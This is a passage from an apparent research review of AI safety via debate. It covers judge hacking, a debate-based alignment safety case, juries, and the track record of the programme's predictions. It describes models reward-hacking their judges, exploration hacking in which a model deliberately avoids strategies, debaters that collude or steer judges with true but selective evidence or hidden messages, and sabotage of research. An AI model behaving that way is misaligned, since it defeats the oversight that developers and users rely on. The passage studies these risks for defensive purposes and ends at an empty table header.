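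Guan and Hou conclude that a winning strategy may exist in theory but not be learnable through ordinary training. The theorem leaves this possibility open. They also say that the failure was structural and not a matter of scale, but their evidence does not support this. The smallest models could not split a question into relevant parts, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. Their abstract says that the models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, but the prover barely changed during training, so it is unlikely to have learned any strategy.

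Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute prover-estimator debate. The experiment shows that a model needs certain skills before it can learn anything from the rewards, above all the ability to break an argument into parts that bear on the conclusion. They recommend checking for these skills first and training the estimator separately before the two sides compete. Models far more capable than theirs are now available, and training one would be a much better test of whether the incentives work.

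### What sets the pace of judge hacking

Kenton's team writes that reward hacking gets worse "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy" (the model being trained). If so, the danger depends on the gap between the model's ability and the judge's, and a developer could reduce it by using a stronger judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether this gap or the judge's own quality matters more.

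Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, without debate, to solve school mathematics problems, using eight judges from several model families in 12 combinations. The judges gave a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning first. All but one were at least as large as the model they judged, but the models still fooled them. With one of the judges, approval of the smaller model's answers rose from 57% to 91% during training, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%.

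To measure how badly a model fooled its judge, Wang used the fraction

*h* = (*F* − *F*₀) / (1 − *F*₀),

where *F*₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted before training and *F* is the share it accepts later. If a judge goes from accepting 27% of wrong answers to accepting 86%, *h* is 0.59 / 0.73, or about 0.81. This means that training has overcome about four-fifths of the judge's original resistance.

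The most informative comparison used two pairs of models:

| | 0.5B model, 3B judge | 1.5B model, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's size relative to the model | 6.3 times | 4.9 times |
| Training steps until *h* reached 0.5 | about 26 | about 90 |
| *h* late in training | 0.82 | 0.41 |

Hacking began 3.5 times sooner in the first pair than in the other, even though the first pair's judge had the larger advantage over its model in both size and skill, Wang's two measures. The gap therefore did not determine how soon hacking began. Across all 12 combinations, models fooled a judge less deeply if it had been better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training (a rank correlation of −0.69). Judge size did not reliably predict the outcome across families, since *h* ended between 0.37 and 0.85 for judges with seven or eight billion parameters.

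With only 12 combinations, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the judge's quality from the effect of the gap. Only one judge was smaller than the model in training, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did. The results therefore provide little evidence about a judge facing a far more capable system, which is the case debate is meant to address. They show that a model can hack a judge larger than itself, so choosing a judge at least as strong as the model in training is not enough to prevent hacking.

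Wang's result suggests that a critic in debate should help to the extent that it makes the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and continues to do so as the debaters adapt. This agrees with the finding by Kenton's team that the proposer's accuracy held up best where the judge's MCC did. In the team's three-turn debates with a weakened judge, the judge's MCC started lower than in two-turn debates with the normal judge, but it declined at a similar rate, and the proposer ended up nearly as accurate. How fast a judge gets worse during training may therefore matter more than how good it is at the start, and testing the judge beforehand would not measure this decline.

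### Tasks without checkable answers

All the 2026 training runs used tasks with known answers so that researchers could measure the results. Kenton's team wants to use debate for other work, such as open-ended research, summaries of very long documents and decisions that involve conflicting values. A mathematical error is usually clear once someone has pointed it out, but on a question of judgement, a false objection may sound as reasonable as a true one. The team expects judges to find persuasive or flattering arguments harder to resist on such questions.

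The mathematics experiment was harder than it needed to be in one respect, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. A wrong step does not prove that the answer is wrong, so even after a good critique the judge might have to solve the problem itself. Debate is supposed to spare the judge that work by narrowing the dispute to one step. A task that rewards sound reasoning might therefore suit debate better.

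Setting up the training may be harder than judging it. The team discovered that the critic needed a word limit partly by seeing the proposer's accuracy collapse. Without an answer key, a critic that won almost every debate would still be an obvious warning, but developers could not easily tell whether a limit of 50 or 500 words gave better answers, or whether a critic that won 60% of its debates deserved to. They could tune these settings on mathematics, but no experiment has yet shown that the settings would work elsewhere.

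In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues suggest training smaller models and judges on such tasks and using a more powerful model's answers in place of the true ones. Researchers could do this now, but they would need to choose the more powerful model carefully, because it might share the judge's weaknesses. Wang found that some wrong answers that had fooled the larger Qwen judges also fooled a Llama model that was not used in the training. If the more powerful model made the same mistakes as the judge, a training run full of judge hacking would look like a success, so human experts would still have to check a sample of the answers. Two months after the Google DeepMind paper, Carro and colleagues still described preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

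## From winning debates to a safe system

A system that wins debates by giving correct answers might still be unsafe. It could behave differently after training, or save its rare errors for when they do the most damage. In fields such as defence, developers address such worries with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a system trained by debate.

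### An AI researcher in a sealed data centre

The imagined system does AI research inside its developer and is slightly better at this than people. The danger is sabotage, such as faked results. One copy of the system answers staff's questions and cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. This second copy spends about 12 hours on a question that would take a person one or two weeks, then sends back a paper. The developer then resets the data centre.

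Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. They argue that debate training can push the share of wrong answers below a small limit, ε, that continued training can keep it there, and that an error rate that low could not cause a disaster in this setting. Their argument depends on six premises.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The game rewards honesty | A proof that covers debaters with limited computing power | Proofs for arguments that are stable or that a debater can write out in full |
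| Training reaches good play | Rewards that level off, and a theory of why they do | One mathematics experiment in which play seemed to settle, and one failure with small models |
| The model explores enough | Tests for winning strategies that the model avoided | Ideas for tests |
| Human input is good enough | Trial debates on questions with known answers | Human judges right in about 58% to 88% of debates in the main studies since 2023 |
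| Behaviour holds up in use | A check that retraining is frequent and reaches every copy | An argument, but no trial |
| The setting tolerates errors | An analysis of how many bad actions a disaster would take | An outline for one imaginary data centre |

Debate is meant for answers that people cannot check, so nobody can compare the system's answers with the truth to test whether the game rewards honesty. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary process that writes out every argument and counterargument and has judges assess every branch. Debate has to give nearly the same answers as this process, and the process has to be right most of the time.

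The protocols for obfuscated arguments address whether debate matches the process, at least for stable arguments. Whether the process itself finds the truth is a separate question. An experienced researcher may know that a project is unpromising but be unable to justify this step by step. A liar could also use a term in two different senses, and a judge who sees only one subclaim would not notice the switch. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate does not include it.

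Once the system is in use, debates continue to assess its answers and actions, and the developer keeps retraining it on the verdicts. A system that had only pretended to be honest during training would therefore face the same incentives afterwards. Compared with a perfectly aligned system, the total loss after *T* decisions is at most on the order of

*ρk*√*T* + *ρε′T*,

where *ρ* is the most damage one decision can do, *k* is the number of decisions between updates and *ε′* is the error rate that training reached. The loss per decision from the first term shrinks as *T* grows. The loss per decision from the second term stays the same, so continued training cannot remove errors that the judges themselves keep making.

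The last premise depends on how many bad actions the system takes in a run. If it takes 10,000 actions and 0.1% are bad, that makes about ten bad actions, which would be tolerable if sabotage needed 50. But an average of 0.1% across runs could also mean that every action is bad in one run out of a thousand. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that each error is as harmful as a hostile system could make it, and such a system would also have reason to concentrate its errors in a few runs. The argument therefore requires a limit on errors in each run as well as a low average. It does not apply where a single action could be disastrous.

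### What training reaches

The theorems, like much of the early theory, describe debaters at equilibrium. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) introduced a mathematical framework for asking when debate favours the truth. Whether training can find equilibrium play is an older question in game theory.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each move a third of the time. A program that keeps learning the best reply to its opponent's latest strategy will cycle through rock, paper and scissors. In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that two players in a finite zero-sum game can avoid this cycling if each replies to the average of the opponent's past play. Their own average play then approaches equilibrium, though this can take a very long time. By 2015 researchers had come so close to equilibrium in a two-player form of poker that a lifetime of play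 would not reveal the difference. Their program had worked through every situation that could arise in the game, which is impossible for arguments in ordinary language.

Go is a more worrying precedent. KataGo, a program trained by self-play, was far stronger than any person, yet in 2023 an amateur beat it in 14 games out of 15. The amateur used a trick found by another program trained specifically to beat KataGo. Self-play had produced superhuman play that was still far from equilibrium.

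Buhl and colleagues suggest a similar test for debate. The developer would freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward fell sharply, it had not reached good play. They acknowledge that they have only weak theoretical support for the premise that training reaches good play. Equilibria are easy to compute in certain games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is not one of them. Kenton's team at Google DeepMind did see play settle in its mathematics experiment, but the critic was often dishonest.

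Training might also stop short of equilibrium because of exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying a strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, a critic might never mention a certain kind of flaw, to keep people from learning about it. Its rewards would level off just as they would at equilibrium. Training an opponent against a frozen debater could expose this, unless the opponent is a copy of the same model and also holds back. Another idea is to sample many arguments from a weaker, trusted model to estimate how much the stronger one should be able to explore.

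Buhl and colleagues see an advantage in stating the problem this way, because researchers would only have to show that the model had not passed up large rewards, without defining scheming or detecting it inside the model. But they do not know how to show this, which they call a major gap. More exploration would also do harm if the judge were unreliable, because the model would discover more ways to fool it.

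### Errors that follow a pattern

The premise about human input is therefore critical, and Buhl and colleagues expect it to be one of the hardest to establish. The danger comes from systematic errors, which model judges already make. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, approvals of wrong solutions made up at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of 20 combinations of models and formats. The safety case would also use a model to simulate human judges, because people could not judge every debate. That model would add its own errors and might collude with the system it was judging.

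Recursive debate can make rare errors matter more, because the debaters influence which small claim reaches the judge. Suppose people wrongly accept 1% of false claims, and a liar can split an argument in 100 ways, each leading to a different false claim. If the errors are scattered at random, the chance that at least one claim will fool the judge is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) studied judge hacking in recursive debate. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and diverse juries might reduce the risk.

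Style can also produce systematic errors. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), in an analysis that combined debates where that side was right with debates where it was wrong. No single technique had a statistically significant effect.

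Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so ordinary rhetoric probably has a smaller effect than the study found. But training similarly selects arguments that sway the judge, and these results suggest that tricks found by testing on models can also work on people. The study does not show which side would gain if both used the same tricks. In self-play both sides would probably learn them, so the effects might partly cancel out.

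### Letting the critic overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a blog post from the same month as the safety case, Irving (2025) proposed designing debate around the assumption that human answers are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, but that nobody knows which ones. (This ε measures human error, not the system's.) The critic may replace the human answers to any questions it chooses, as long as those questions make up no more than a fraction ε of μ. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win only with an argument that would survive that many errors, wherever they occurred.

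The critic has to fix its choices in advance, but a full list of them would be too long to write down. Irving's solution uses the fresh copies from cross-examination. The protocol saves a copy of the critic at the start and checks, one question at a time, whether that copy rejects the human answer. The judge also tests the copy on random questions from μ to check that it does not reject too many human answers.

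The choice of μ is a serious difficulty. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer nearly every debate into that 1%. A low error rate on everyday questions would then be no evidence of safety. Developers can watch trained debaters to see which questions their debates lead to, but they would still need to know how often people get those questions wrong.

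One of two objections Wei Dai raised in comments on the post was that nobody can measure ε on questions without known answers. Irving replied that if μ were known, teams of experts with more time could check a sample. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until debate stopped making progress and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing". Developers would be setting ε by how much caution still lets debate make progress, which could be much less caution than the human error rate requires.

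Dai's other objection was that the critic might overrule everything relevant to the dispute. If μ covers 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, the critic can replace 100 answers, so a proposer whose case rests on 30 expert judgements would lose all of them. If ε is 0.1%, the critic can replace only ten. If 26 of the 30 judgements originally supported the claim, 16 still would, a majority. Like the stability assumption, the rule therefore favours arguments with plenty of independent support, which may not exist for an important but narrow question.

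### What a jury can and cannot correct

Using several judges seems an obvious remedy. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) applies the classical Condorcet jury theorem to AI agents. According to the theorem, a larger jury is more likely to be right if its members choose between two options, are equally competent, make their errors independently and are right more often than not. For example, if each of 11 such jurors has an 80% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99% of the time.

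By the same arithmetic, a majority is less reliable than a single juror on questions that mislead most people. If each juror has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of an 11-person jury will be right about 25% of the time. Training gives debaters a reason to look for such questions.

Real judges' errors aren't independent either. According to *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), groups of three people labelling images were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Even among the most accurate tenth of participants in a forecasting project, groups of three were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with the 0.15% that independence would predict.

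For *K* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, a formula in *SLMJury* (2026) implies that the panel reduces random variation only as much as

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)

independent judges would. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, that is about two, the figure in the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three models was right 89.61% of the time and the best single model 89.55%. This is also a problem for the safety case's final check, in which the developer accepts a paper only if it passes several debates in a row. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate independently, it would pass five in a row only 0.03% of the time. If one weakness in the judge let it through, it could pass all five.

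Diversity helps by reducing the number of claims that fool most of the jury. In the earlier example, a liar with 100 ways to argue had a 63% chance of finding a claim that would fool the judge. If the jury has three kinds of judge, each independently wrong about 1% of claims, a majority will be wrong about only 0.03%, and the liar's chance falls to 3%. If all three are wrong about the same claims, the liar's chance stays at 63%.

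Voudouris, Witte and Akata left open how to choose such a jury, whether its members should talk to one another, how much weight to give their confidence, and whether to mix people with AI models. Carro and colleagues provide some early answers. They found that separate voting worked well for people, and they also studied model judges in the minority on a panel of seven. On panels of copies of one model, minority judges with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it 8.6% of the time. On mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. However, the debaters argued for statements fixed in advance. A real test of a jury would let debaters search for claims that its members get wrong together.

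### A correct verdict from a steering transcript

Even a perfect jury would not control everything that a debate conveys. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The proposer correctly argues that it is, but also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance. Evidence about either the design or rusted bolts would establish the danger, so the proposer chooses the bolts. Every statement is true and the verdict is correct. The critic has nothing to gain by objecting, because it would lose a dispute over a true claim. The judge may then dismiss the maintenance contractor, even though nobody debated that decision.

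The same freedom exists whenever a question has several correct answers. Holland and colleagues use the example of searching a list for any one of several marked entries. If three are in the first half of the list and one is in the second, an unbiased search returns an entry from the first half 75% of the time. But a debater can favour either half to send a message and still give a correct answer.

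Their theorem covers only the small shifts in stated probabilities mentioned earlier. For the least sensitive computations, these shifts are smaller than 0.05 percentage points, so a message would take millions of rounds to build up. They propose a partial remedy that lets the critic challenge a persistent lean across many rounds. Checking 100 rounds together can reveal a lean about ten times smaller than checking one round can, but it gives the judge more work. This remedy would not help with the bridge, where a single choice of evidence is enough and no stated probability is wrong.

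Buhl and colleagues had warned of a version of this problem, in which a research paper could contain true but subtly misleading claims that debate would miss. They suggested debating the system's actions as well as the finished paper. The safety case equates honesty with correct answers, so a system could satisfy the case's central claim and still steer the people who rely on it.

### Testable problems and relocated ones

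Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". They sketched it to find out what was missing, and the sketch became the basis for the alignment section of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda. The sketch's value to the programme therefore depends on whether supplying the missing pieces is easier than achieving the original goal of supervising a system whose answers people cannot check.

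Researchers can prove or refute claims about a protocol, and they can test whether training converges and whether a new opponent can overturn the result. Jury design has also become an experimental question. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Buhl and Irving worked with cognitive scientists including Voudouris, whose expertise is relevant to the premise about human input.

That premise leaves much of the original difficulty in place. To know that debate works on uncheckable questions, developers must know how often people are wrong about the small claims at the end of those debates. These claims should be easier to investigate than the original questions. A developer could collect them from trained debaters, give a random sample to expert teams with plenty of time, and compare the experts' answers with the ordinary judges'. The experts might share some of the judges' errors, but the comparison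 would measure human error on the claims that matter. The 2026 training runs used model judges, so they could not supply this human error rate.

Google DeepMind's safety case for a different claim, that a model was incapable of dangerous scheming, ran into the same difficulty. It relied partly on the assumption that oversight of AI systems would work at least as well as oversight of employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes the counter-argument that the company had asserted this without demonstrating it. Buhl and colleagues are more open about depending on human judgement and describe experiments that would test it.

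The exploration premise is further from a solution. It replaces the vague question of whether a model is scheming with the clearer question of whether it has passed up rewards, but there is still no reliable way to answer that for a model more capable than its supervisors. The sketch therefore gave the programme a useful list of problems about protocols, training and juries, but it moved the hardest part of the safety argument into its premises about exploration and human error.

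## Which predictions held and which changes were ad hoc

Debate researchers have often said in advance what they expected to find, so readers can check their record. They hedged many of these statements, and the 2018 paper presents most of its claims as hopes. Some of the clearest predictions come from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), which called for experiments with people in every role so that research would not have to wait for better language models. Irving and Askell described debate as an amplifier that should make judges less biased if they correct their biases when someone points them out, and more biased if they welcome anything that confirms those biases. They therefore expected debate to work above some threshold of judging ability and fail below it, though they called this "only intuition".

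### Sixteen predictions

| Date | Source | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Irving and colleagues | Lying is harder than refuting a lie | Mixed: liars usually lose when a quotation can expose them, but trained critics can win with false objections |
| 2018 | Irving and colleagues | Both debaters are honest at equilibrium | Failed in the one training run where play seemed to settle |
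| 2018 | Irving and colleagues | Self-play settles near an equilibrium | Mixed: it did in mathematics, but only with a word limit |
| 2018 | Irving and colleagues | Debate costs little or no capability | Mixed: better than training on the judge alone, worse than training on true answers |
| 2018 | Irving and colleagues | A debater that learns to manipulate the judge may reveal this by always winning | Held for critics without a word limit |
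| 2018 | Irving and colleagues | Several judges may do better than one | Mixed: voting helped people but not models |
| 2019 | Irving and Askell | Debate works only above a threshold of judging ability | Mixed: very weak judges do badly, but nobody has located the threshold in advance |
| 2019 | Irving and Askell | Debate amplifies the biases of uncritical judges | Mixed: true of some models, but not seen in people |
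| 2019 | Irving and Askell | Strong debaters will often agree, so ties will be common | Untested |
| 2020 | Barnes and colleagues | Under good rules, honest debaters clearly win before lay judges | Failed |
| 2020 | Barnes and Christiano | Robust arguments escape the obfuscation problem | Untested |
| 2023 | Anthropic | Judges become more accurate as debaters become stronger | Mixed: held for hidden texts, less clear elsewhere |
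| 2023 | Bowman | Judges trained on checkable questions can handle harder, unfamiliar ones | Untested |
| 2023 | Bowman | Judges who may leave a debate undecided are right when they do decide | Mixed: confident verdicts are better but still often wrong |
| 2024 | Michael | Competitive results will probably need a lot of human feedback | Failed in mathematics, where debate beat its baseline without any |
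| 2026 | Kenton and colleagues | An extra turn helps more when the judge is weaker | Held in one experiment |

Half of the predictions had mixed results, partly because they were so broad. "Lying is harder than refuting a lie" covers every kind of question and judge, so it was almost bound to hold for some and fail for others. The failure of Michael's prediction favours debate, since the method needed less human work than expected, at least in mathematics.

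The prediction that stronger debaters lead judges to more accurate answers is probably the programme's best success. Anthropic hoped to see this effect in 2023 but found no strong sign of it, and blamed the limited ability of the models then available. This explanation was more than an excuse because it implied that the effect would appear later, and in 2024 Khan's team and Arnesen's team both found it. But Arnesen's debaters were copies of a small model, so limited ability may not have been the reason for Anthropic's result. All three studies used questions about a text hidden from the judge, so the evidence comes from only one kind of task.

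Carro and colleagues provide some evidence on the amplifier prediction. They instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about a topic, then had it judge a more specific question.

| Instructed belief | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92% → 75% |
| False | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11% → 21% |

Debate pushed the model further in the direction it already leaned. A likely reason is that a judge in a debate always hears someone defend its existing belief, while a consultant contradicts that belief half the time. Results varied for other models that started with a false belief. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. People who started with a false belief also became more accurate, so the worst version of the prediction has not held for human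 judges.

The same paper suggests that the results from its panels of model judges could challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, even though those with the correct answer were more confident. But the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.22 after accounting for confidence). The judges were also discussing a finished debate and had nothing to gain by winning, so this is only weak evidence about debate itself.

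The two predictions about weak judges are hard to test together. Irving and Askell expected debate to fail when the judge is too weak, while Kenton's team expected an extra turn to help a weak judge most. Both could be true if the weakened judge in the Google DeepMind experiment was still strong enough for debate to work. But unless someone measures that threshold beforehand, any result will fit both predictions. A judge's accuracy before the debate doesn't measure it well enough. In Carro's study, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both started at about 85%, yet debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy and, if anything, lowered Claude Sonnet 4's. People in the main debate group started much lower, at 41.3%, and gained about 16 points.

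Nobody has properly tested the prediction about ties either. Google DeepMind's critic models conceded less and less as training went on, but conceding could only lower their reward. Kenton's team tried allowing draws in preliminary runs, which did no better than the baseline, but the team didn't report how often the debaters agreed.

### Six changes to the method

Lakatos called a change ad hoc if it predicts nothing new, if none of its new predictions come true, or if it does not follow from the programme's plan. Debate's plan is to force debaters to commit to claims and to narrow their disputes.

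| Change | New prediction | Test so far | Ad hoc? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a text from the judge | Gains will carry over to judges who reason less well | Mostly did not carry over | Not at first, but increasingly |
| Replace recursion with one free-form transcript | Judges can avoid mistakes by leaving debates undecided | Partly tested, never on obfuscated arguments | Yes, because it departs from the plan |
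| Let debaters choose sides | Training will improve the proposer's answers | Held in mathematics | No |
| Assume stable arguments | The number of checks depends on fragility, not length | Untested | Follows the plan but lacks confirmation |
| Limit the critic's words | None stated beyond the runs it rescued | None | Yes, mostly a patch |
| Use several judges | Diverse juries will resist judge hacking | Tested only with untrained debaters | No |

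Irving and colleagues proposed hiding information from the judge in 2018 because AI systems were still weaker than people at most tasks. They said they were replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". This was a reasonable way to begin, and real quotations suit the approach because a liar can't alter them. But Bowman pointed out in 2023 that if a debate about a story goes on long enough, the debaters will have quoted the whole story, and the judge can read it and ignore their arguments. Questions about a hidden story are therefore a poor test of long arguments. Continuing to rely on them, now that the gains have carried over so poorly, would protect debate by restricting it to the cases where it works.

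The free-form transcript, from an agenda that Bowman and Tamera Lanham drafted for Anthropic and New York University in 2023, is a more serious departure. The judge reads the whole conversation, and no rule makes the debaters narrow their dispute. Bowman and Lanham expected this to make debate less brittle, but accepted that some questions would take enormous effort to settle and others would perhaps be impossible. Bowman acknowledged that this version of debate can't establish an answer if even the simplest argument for it is too complex for a human judge. The original proposal was meant to reach such cases.

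The agenda addressed obfuscated arguments by letting judges leave a debate undecided when neither side had made a complete case. This only works if judges can tell when they have been convinced for good reasons. In the New York study, judges still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions. In Carro and colleagues' study, keeping only the most confident 28% of verdicts raised accuracy from 61% to only 75%.

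In Anthropic's agenda, researchers also train the judge alongside the debaters, using known answers. The 2018 paper had warned that joint training would be "particularly bad as a test of debate", because debate is supposed to work when nobody knows the truth. Anthropic had a good answer to this objection, which was to train the judge on checkable tasks, freeze it, and then train debaters on a new kind of task. Running this experiment would have given the agenda a risky prediction of its own, but none of the later training runs did so. Google DeepMind froze its judge but had never trained it on debates.

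Letting debaters choose sides only partially restored a rule from 2018. Irving and colleagues had assigned a liar only in experiments, partly because human debaters might be too honest to test the method. In the mathematics runs, the proposer chooses its answer, but the critic gains only when the judge rejects that answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* lets the critic agree, but also lets both debaters win. Irving and colleagues had argued against that kind of reward because the debaters could collude on a consistent lie. The reward did no harm in an experiment without training, but it could matter a great deal if researchers trained models with it.

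The stability assumption extends the plan and yields precise predictions, so it is not an ad hoc change. However, the only training experiment on prover-estimator debate, by Guan and Hou, did not test those predictions.

The word limit has some basis in the original 2018 proposal, which kept statements short partly so that no single message could manipulate the judge. But Kenton and colleagues introduced their limit after critics had come to dominate the game, so the success of the limited runs can't count as a prediction of the theory. Their limit is also stricter in that the critic gets a single turn of at most 150 words, whereas a debater in the 2018 proposal could follow one short statement with another. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar results, so the outcome doesn't depend on choosing one of these limits in particular. A useful theory would predict how the right limit depends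 on the judge and the task.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues also suggested using several judges as a remedy for bias. Carro's results only partly support this. Increasing a panel from three model judges to seven did not significantly change its final accuracy under any of the tested methods for combining opinions. Discussion improved accuracy only in diverse panels of seven. The experiment could not test the more important prediction that a jury will withstand debaters trained to exploit it.

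### Three measures of success

Until 2024 most experiments measured judge accuracy. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment and the small Qwen training study made proposer accuracy their main measure. Kenton's team also reported proposer accuracy but put more weight on resistance to reward hacking. The team defined reward hacking as a decline during training in how well the judge's verdicts match the truth.

These measures can give conflicting results. For example, the Qwen run in which the proposer improved while the judge got worse counts as a success by one measure and as reward hacking by another.

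There is a good case that the change returned debate to its original purpose. The 2018 paper proposed debate as a training method, and researchers used judge accuracy as a convenient substitute while they could not train good debaters. Michael said in October 2024, well before the 2026 training results, that supervisors could now reach higher accuracy but the aim was to make the models themselves more accurate. Researchers therefore did not invent the new goal to rescue those results. Resistance to reward hacking also addresses the problem debate was meant to solve.

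Researchers arguably changed their goal by dropping two parts of the original hypothesis: that debate would produce honest answers far beyond the judge's own ability, and that both debaters would be honest. A method can resist reward hacking without achieving either. For example, a model that learned nothing during training would resist it perfectly. In the Google DeepMind experiment, debate's accuracy levelled off below that of training on true answers, and Kenton and colleagues cannot yet explain why. The lasting plateau is useful to developers, but it is a smaller achievement than the one hoped for in the 2018 paper.

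The clearest example of a lowered standard concerns the critic's honesty. After its critic learned to condemn every solution, the Qwen study suggested that this might be acceptable if the proposal is all that matters. That may be right in practice, but the suggestion came after the result, and it removes one way the original theory could fail. Its researchers have also begun to think that AI companies may want to use their strongest models as judges, though they still see value in experiments with weaker ones. Dropping the weaker judge would be a bigger change, because it is part of debate's hard core.

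Proposer accuracy is the easiest of the three measures to defend because it follows from the original proposal and reflects what users would get. Resistance to reward hacking is valuable for keeping that accuracy high when nobody can check it, but it can't replace accuracy.

### How much freedom the researchers had

Researchers who run debates have to choose the questions, the instructions for each debater and judge, the number of turns and the measure of success. If they try several versions and report the best, debate will look better than it is. Suppose ten sets of instructions work equally well, and each is tested independently with a standard error of about three percentage points. On average, the best of the ten will appear 4.6 points better than it is. Many of debate's reported advantages are no larger than that.

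One risk in debate research is that results depend on how well the instructions are written. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, simpler instructions for the judge cut one of debate's gains roughly in half. The Qwen researchers worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for consultancy. Arcadia Alignment did not study how much its results depended on the debaters' instructions, and its main analysis used 28 questions chosen for their difficulty. It found broadly the same pattern when it repeated the analysis on 30 questions drawn at random from those the model solved some of the time, which is better evidence than another analysis of the original questions would have been.

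Kenton's team adjusted the debate runs after seeing early failures, but it also tried to improve the baseline, once by having the judge compare two solutions and once by having the model write short, numbered steps. Both versions did worse than the ordinary baseline, which makes it less likely that debate won only because nobody had tried to improve the baseline. However, the team gives no figures for several of its preliminary debate experiments, including those that led to the word limit.

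Small samples add to the problem. Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 200 people, which is more planning than most debate studies report. But that number was for detecting a medium-sized interaction between the procedure and people's prior beliefs, whereas their main result is a before-and-after comparison within one group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% accuracy after consultancy and 60% after debate, a study would need about 390 people in each group. Their two groups had 80 and 92 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 20 percentage points.

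Few debate researchers have preregistered their tests by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Anthropic's 2023 update lists criteria that its experiments had to meet before training began. For example, a judge that read the debate had to beat one that saw only the question and the possible answers. The criteria were useful for deciding whether to continue, but they were easy to meet because the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Anthropic also published the criteria together with the results, so readers have to trust its account of its plans.

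Debate researchers have reported their failures openly, though. Parrish's team put its null results in the titles of two papers, the Palaestra group published its negative results before its positive ones, and Anthropic reported the missing trend. Selective reporting is therefore unlikely to explain all of debate's successes. It could still explain much of the difference between a gain of two or three points and no gain, particularly where researchers used the same questions to choose the instructions and measure the result.

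## Rival methods for the same problem

Lakatos would not have given up on debate because of untested predictions and ad hoc patches alone. "There is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory," he wrote in 1970. The better theory had to explain what the old one got right, predict facts that the old one made improbable or ruled out, and have some of its new predictions confirmed. By the same standard, a rival to debate should match its successes, work in some cases where debate fails, and have experimental evidence to support it.

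### Critique without a contest

The closest rival to debate is critique, which stops after the first objection. One model writes an answer, another says what is wrong with it, and the judge decides. The critic has no stake in the verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticise.

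In that paper's experiments, rebuttals added almost nothing to the first critique. In the three pairs of models that benefited from debate, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved was 7.3 to 10 percentage points lower after debate than after consultancy, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions in both. A single critique therefore accounts for most of debate's success with untrained models, and it takes less computation than a full debate.

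Training is harder for this rival because the critic needs a reward. Developers who know the right answers can reward accurate criticism, but then they hardly need a judge. If they don't know the answers, the reward has to come from the judge, and a critic rewarded for persuading the judge is a debater. Google DeepMind's two-turn debates consisted of one answer and one critique, and differed from plain critique only in what the critic was rewarded for. A developer could train an honest critic on checkable problems and then use it on problems that can't be checked, which would be a real alternative to debate if its honesty carried over.

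Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, suggest criticising the critiques too. They expect each level to be easier than the one below, as when a manager assesses a report instead of redoing the work. In their main experiment, 32 graduates answered exam questions in sets of 64, compared pairs of other people's answers, compared pairs of those comparisons, and so on. A third-level critique draws on about seven pieces of work, so the fair comparison is a majority vote among seven separate answers.

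| Percentage correct | One answer | Vote of seven answers | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
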